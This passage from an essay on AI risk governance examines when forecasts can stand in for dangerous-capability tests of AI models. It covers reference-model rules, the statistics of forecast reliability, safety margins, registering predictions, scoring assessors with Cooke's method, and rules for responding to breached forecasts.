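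This rule is a fairly safe way to replace a test with a prediction, because the developer has already run some tests on the new model and predicts only that the others would show nothing worse. Claude Mythos Preview could not have qualified by comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, since it scored higher on every hacking test. The rule could still fail if the quick benchmarks are too easy, because two models that both score 98% may differ greatly in how well they do harder tasks. It also depends on the developer recognising in advance which differences in training could matter. Another weakness is that models released before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment.

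METR's ceiling on OpenAI's time horizons asked much more of a prediction, since it covered models that METR had not tested.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a method produces upper bounds, and each bound holds with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that n bounds all hold is rⁿ. If all n have held, the 95% lower limit on the method's reliability is the value of r that would make such a run only 5% likely:

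r = 0.05^(1/n)

| Bounds that have all held | 95% lower limit on reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The best guess for r is higher than the lower limit. If all values of r are assumed equally likely at the start, five successes out of five give an expected reliability of 6/7, or 86%. But the people writing a safety case have to consider how unreliable the method might be, and five successes leave that very uncertain. A single failure raises the number of bounds needed for a lower limit of 95% from 59 to 93.

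A developer that releases four models a year would need almost 15 years to collect 59 cases, and its training methods would change many times before then. Making 15 predictions about each model would produce 60 bounds in a year, but they would not be independent. Combining several developers' records helps more, though an industry-wide advance can still cause many misses at once. METR's ceiling held for three OpenAI models, but it was one bound, so it belongs in the first row of the table.

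### What a "no" is worth

Assessors may also predict whether a model will cross a threshold. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of new models cross it, and that assessors predict "it will not" for 95% of the models that stay below and 40% of those that cross. Out of 1,000 models, they would make this prediction correctly for 855 and wrongly for 40.

| Assessors' prediction | Models that cross | Models that stay below | Total |
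|---|---|---|---|
| "It will" | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| "It will not" | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 models that the assessors expect to stay below the threshold, 40 cross it, or about 4.5%. A prediction of "no" therefore lowers the chance of crossing from 10% to 4.5%, which is useful but leaves almost half of the original risk. A prediction of "yes" raises the chance to 57%. These predictions would be very helpful for deciding when to prepare safeguards early, but much less helpful for deciding when to skip a test.

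The assessors' predictions are right for 91.5% of all models, but predicting that every model will stay below the threshold would be right for 90%. When most models stay below the threshold, overall accuracy is weak evidence of safety, so a developer should ask what share of the dangerous models the assessors miss.

To bring the chance of crossing after a "no" down to 1%, the assessors could miss no more than about 9% of the models that cross. Such a low miss rate would be difficult to show. If ten models had crossed and the assessors had missed four, the 95% interval for their true miss rate would run from 12% to 74%. The chance of crossing after a "no" could then be from 1.4% to 8%. There may not be ten usable cases, since developers often apply precautionary labels without establishing whether a model has crossed.

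### How far to rely on predictions

A stable trend in a dangerous capability itself would be much better evidence than a stable trend in a related measure. GPT-4's training loss and Claude Opus 4.7's place on Anthropic's capability index were both close to what the trends from earlier models predicted. But these measures average over many skills, while a dangerous capability is usually specific, and the same index trend underestimated Mythos Preview.

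Another reason for confidence is that a surprise seems less likely when a new model differs little from one the developer has tested thoroughly, though a small change in training can still produce a large change in a particular skill. Small improvements also add up. Ten successive improvements of 3 points would total 30 points, although no model would look very different from the one before. A developer can avoid overlooking this total by comparing each new model with the last one it tested fully, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

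Safety margins can absorb forecast errors, but they need to be large. With errors like those in GPT-5's benchmark predictions, 95% confidence requires a margin of about 29 points. Only models far below the threshold have that much margin, but developers have the most reason to worry about models close to it.

Trend breaks are the main argument against relying on a forecast, because a developer can't tell from a fitted trend when it will fail. The developer can still add a margin for breaks of ordinary size. Epoch AI estimates that a 13-month margin would probably have been enough for Mythos Preview's hacking ability. But if the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sevenfold in 13 months, so the developer could rely on the forecast only for models predicted to be below about a seventh of the threshold.

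Changes in training methods can also make old data misleading, as they did when reasoning models arrived. A developer usually knows when it has changed its methods and can treat earlier forecasts as void, but outsiders may not know. Even the developer doesn't always know which skills a change will affect. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, so a rule that voided forecasts only for directly trained skills would not have voided forecasts of that skill.

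The shortage of independent cases is the hardest objection to answer. Developers could practise predicting harmless skills, for which there are many more tests, and learn how often their bounds fail. But they would have to show that a method that works for history exams also works for hacking or biology. That is a strong assumption, because human forecasters' errors differed a lot between subjects.

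A prediction could reasonably replace a test for a short time if the last model was far below the threshold, the developer had not changed its methods, and a real test was due soon. Without those conditions, the developer should use the prediction to decide which test to run first.

### Registering predictions and scoring assessors

A registered prediction should specify the test conditions and a confidence level, and list the test results that the forecaster had already seen. To protect its secrets, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the prediction before testing and the prediction itself afterwards. It would also have to publish how many predictions it made, because otherwise it could reveal only those that came true.

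Researchers have registered forecasts about AI models, but mostly for harmless skills, as with OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's programming performance and Howe's tests on small models. In both cases, the forecaster kept the record.

Timeline estimates under the European Union's code come closer to independent registration. Developers must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, including these estimates, within five business days of approving it. They must also explain any later changes. The AI Office could therefore compare the estimates with what happened, but the public may see only a summary.

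Anthropic has agreed to grade its progress on its safety goals in public. It must also review its past risk reports, looking at changes in safeguards, decisions to use new models internally, and missed goals. That list doesn't include earlier expectations about capabilities, although adding them would be simple.

Scoring assessors on questions with known answers would help a developer decide whose predictions to trust. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a well-known way of doing this. Each assessor gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. Some are the questions the developer cares about, and others are "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know but the assessors don't. A calibrated assessor should see 5% of the seed answers fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above. Cooke measures the distance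 from this pattern with

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each range, and pᵢ is the expected share. A range with no answers adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a calibrated assessor would do at least this badly by chance. Here are two invented assessors with ten seed questions each.

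| Where the answer fell | Expected share | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5th to 50th | 45% | 5 | 3 |
| 50th to 95th | 45% | 4 | 4 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Assessor B underestimated too often. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the assessor's ranges are, so that nobody can score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. He gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. If A and B gave equally narrow ranges, A's forecast would count about 11 times as much as B's. With only ten questions, the probabilities are approximate, and changing one or two answers could change the weights a lot.

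The seed questions have to resemble the real ones. In the 2022 tournament, subject experts did better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks, but superforecasters came closest to the success rates in the laboratory trial with novices. Weighting forecasters by their answers to seed questions about benchmarks might therefore have favored the wrong people for that trial. Developers could use unpublished results from their own earlier models as seeds. These would also work for AI assessors, whose training data could not contain the answers.

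The survey about the laboratory trial came close to testing this approach on AI, because its researchers ranked the respondents by accuracy after learning the answers. If the trial is repeated, Active Site could use those answers as seeds to weight the same people's forecasts.

### Setting margins and responding to surprises

Under the European Union's code, developers set a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", possible under-elicitation and later improvements. METR's template also suggests using historical precedent, and OpenAI promises "appropriate" margins. None of these texts specifies the size of the margin or a formula for calculating it.

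A developer could start with a margin equal to its largest past underestimate. If it has n past errors, and the next one is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, that margin will be enough with probability n/(n + 1). It would take 19 past errors to reach 95%.

In forecasts of AI benchmarks, a single result can change such a margin substantially. The largest underestimate in the 2025 survey, on the four benchmarks with percentage scores, was 20 points, so a 20-point margin would be enough with probability 4/5 (80%). Adding the four results from the 2021 contest raises the probability to 8/9 (89%), but one result on MATH increases the margin to 37.6 points. Both probabilities are rough because the eight errors came from different groups of forecasters and are not independent.

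A developer should also decide in advance what it will do if a result exceeds the predicted bound. Otherwise it can explain away each surprise as a special case. The plan might be to repeat the affected test with better elicitation, delay wider access until the retest is done, and stop relying on other predictions made with the same method.

A rule like this needs to allow for chance. If a developer sets 20 independent bounds, each with 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail even if the method is sound. The chance of four or more failures is 1.6%. The developer could respond to one failure by examining that capability more closely, and to four by suspending use of the whole forecasting method. When the bounds tend to fail together, several failures are weaker evidence against the method, but they still call for a full round of testing.

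The European Union's code already contains parts of such a rule. Developers who follow it must name the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for a model's safety would no longer hold, and they could include a breached forecast among them. If one of those conditions occurs, or new evidence suggests that the assessment was materially wrong, they must update their report on the model. Most updates are due within a "reasonable" time, with no fixed deadline.

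METR's template has a similar gap. If a reference model no longer qualifies as safe, the developer has six months to find another one or fully assess the models that relied on it. If the AI Security Institute's faster trend held, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow 2.4-fold in that time. A shorter deadline for the most capable models would shorten the time that people use them based on a comparison that is no longer valid.
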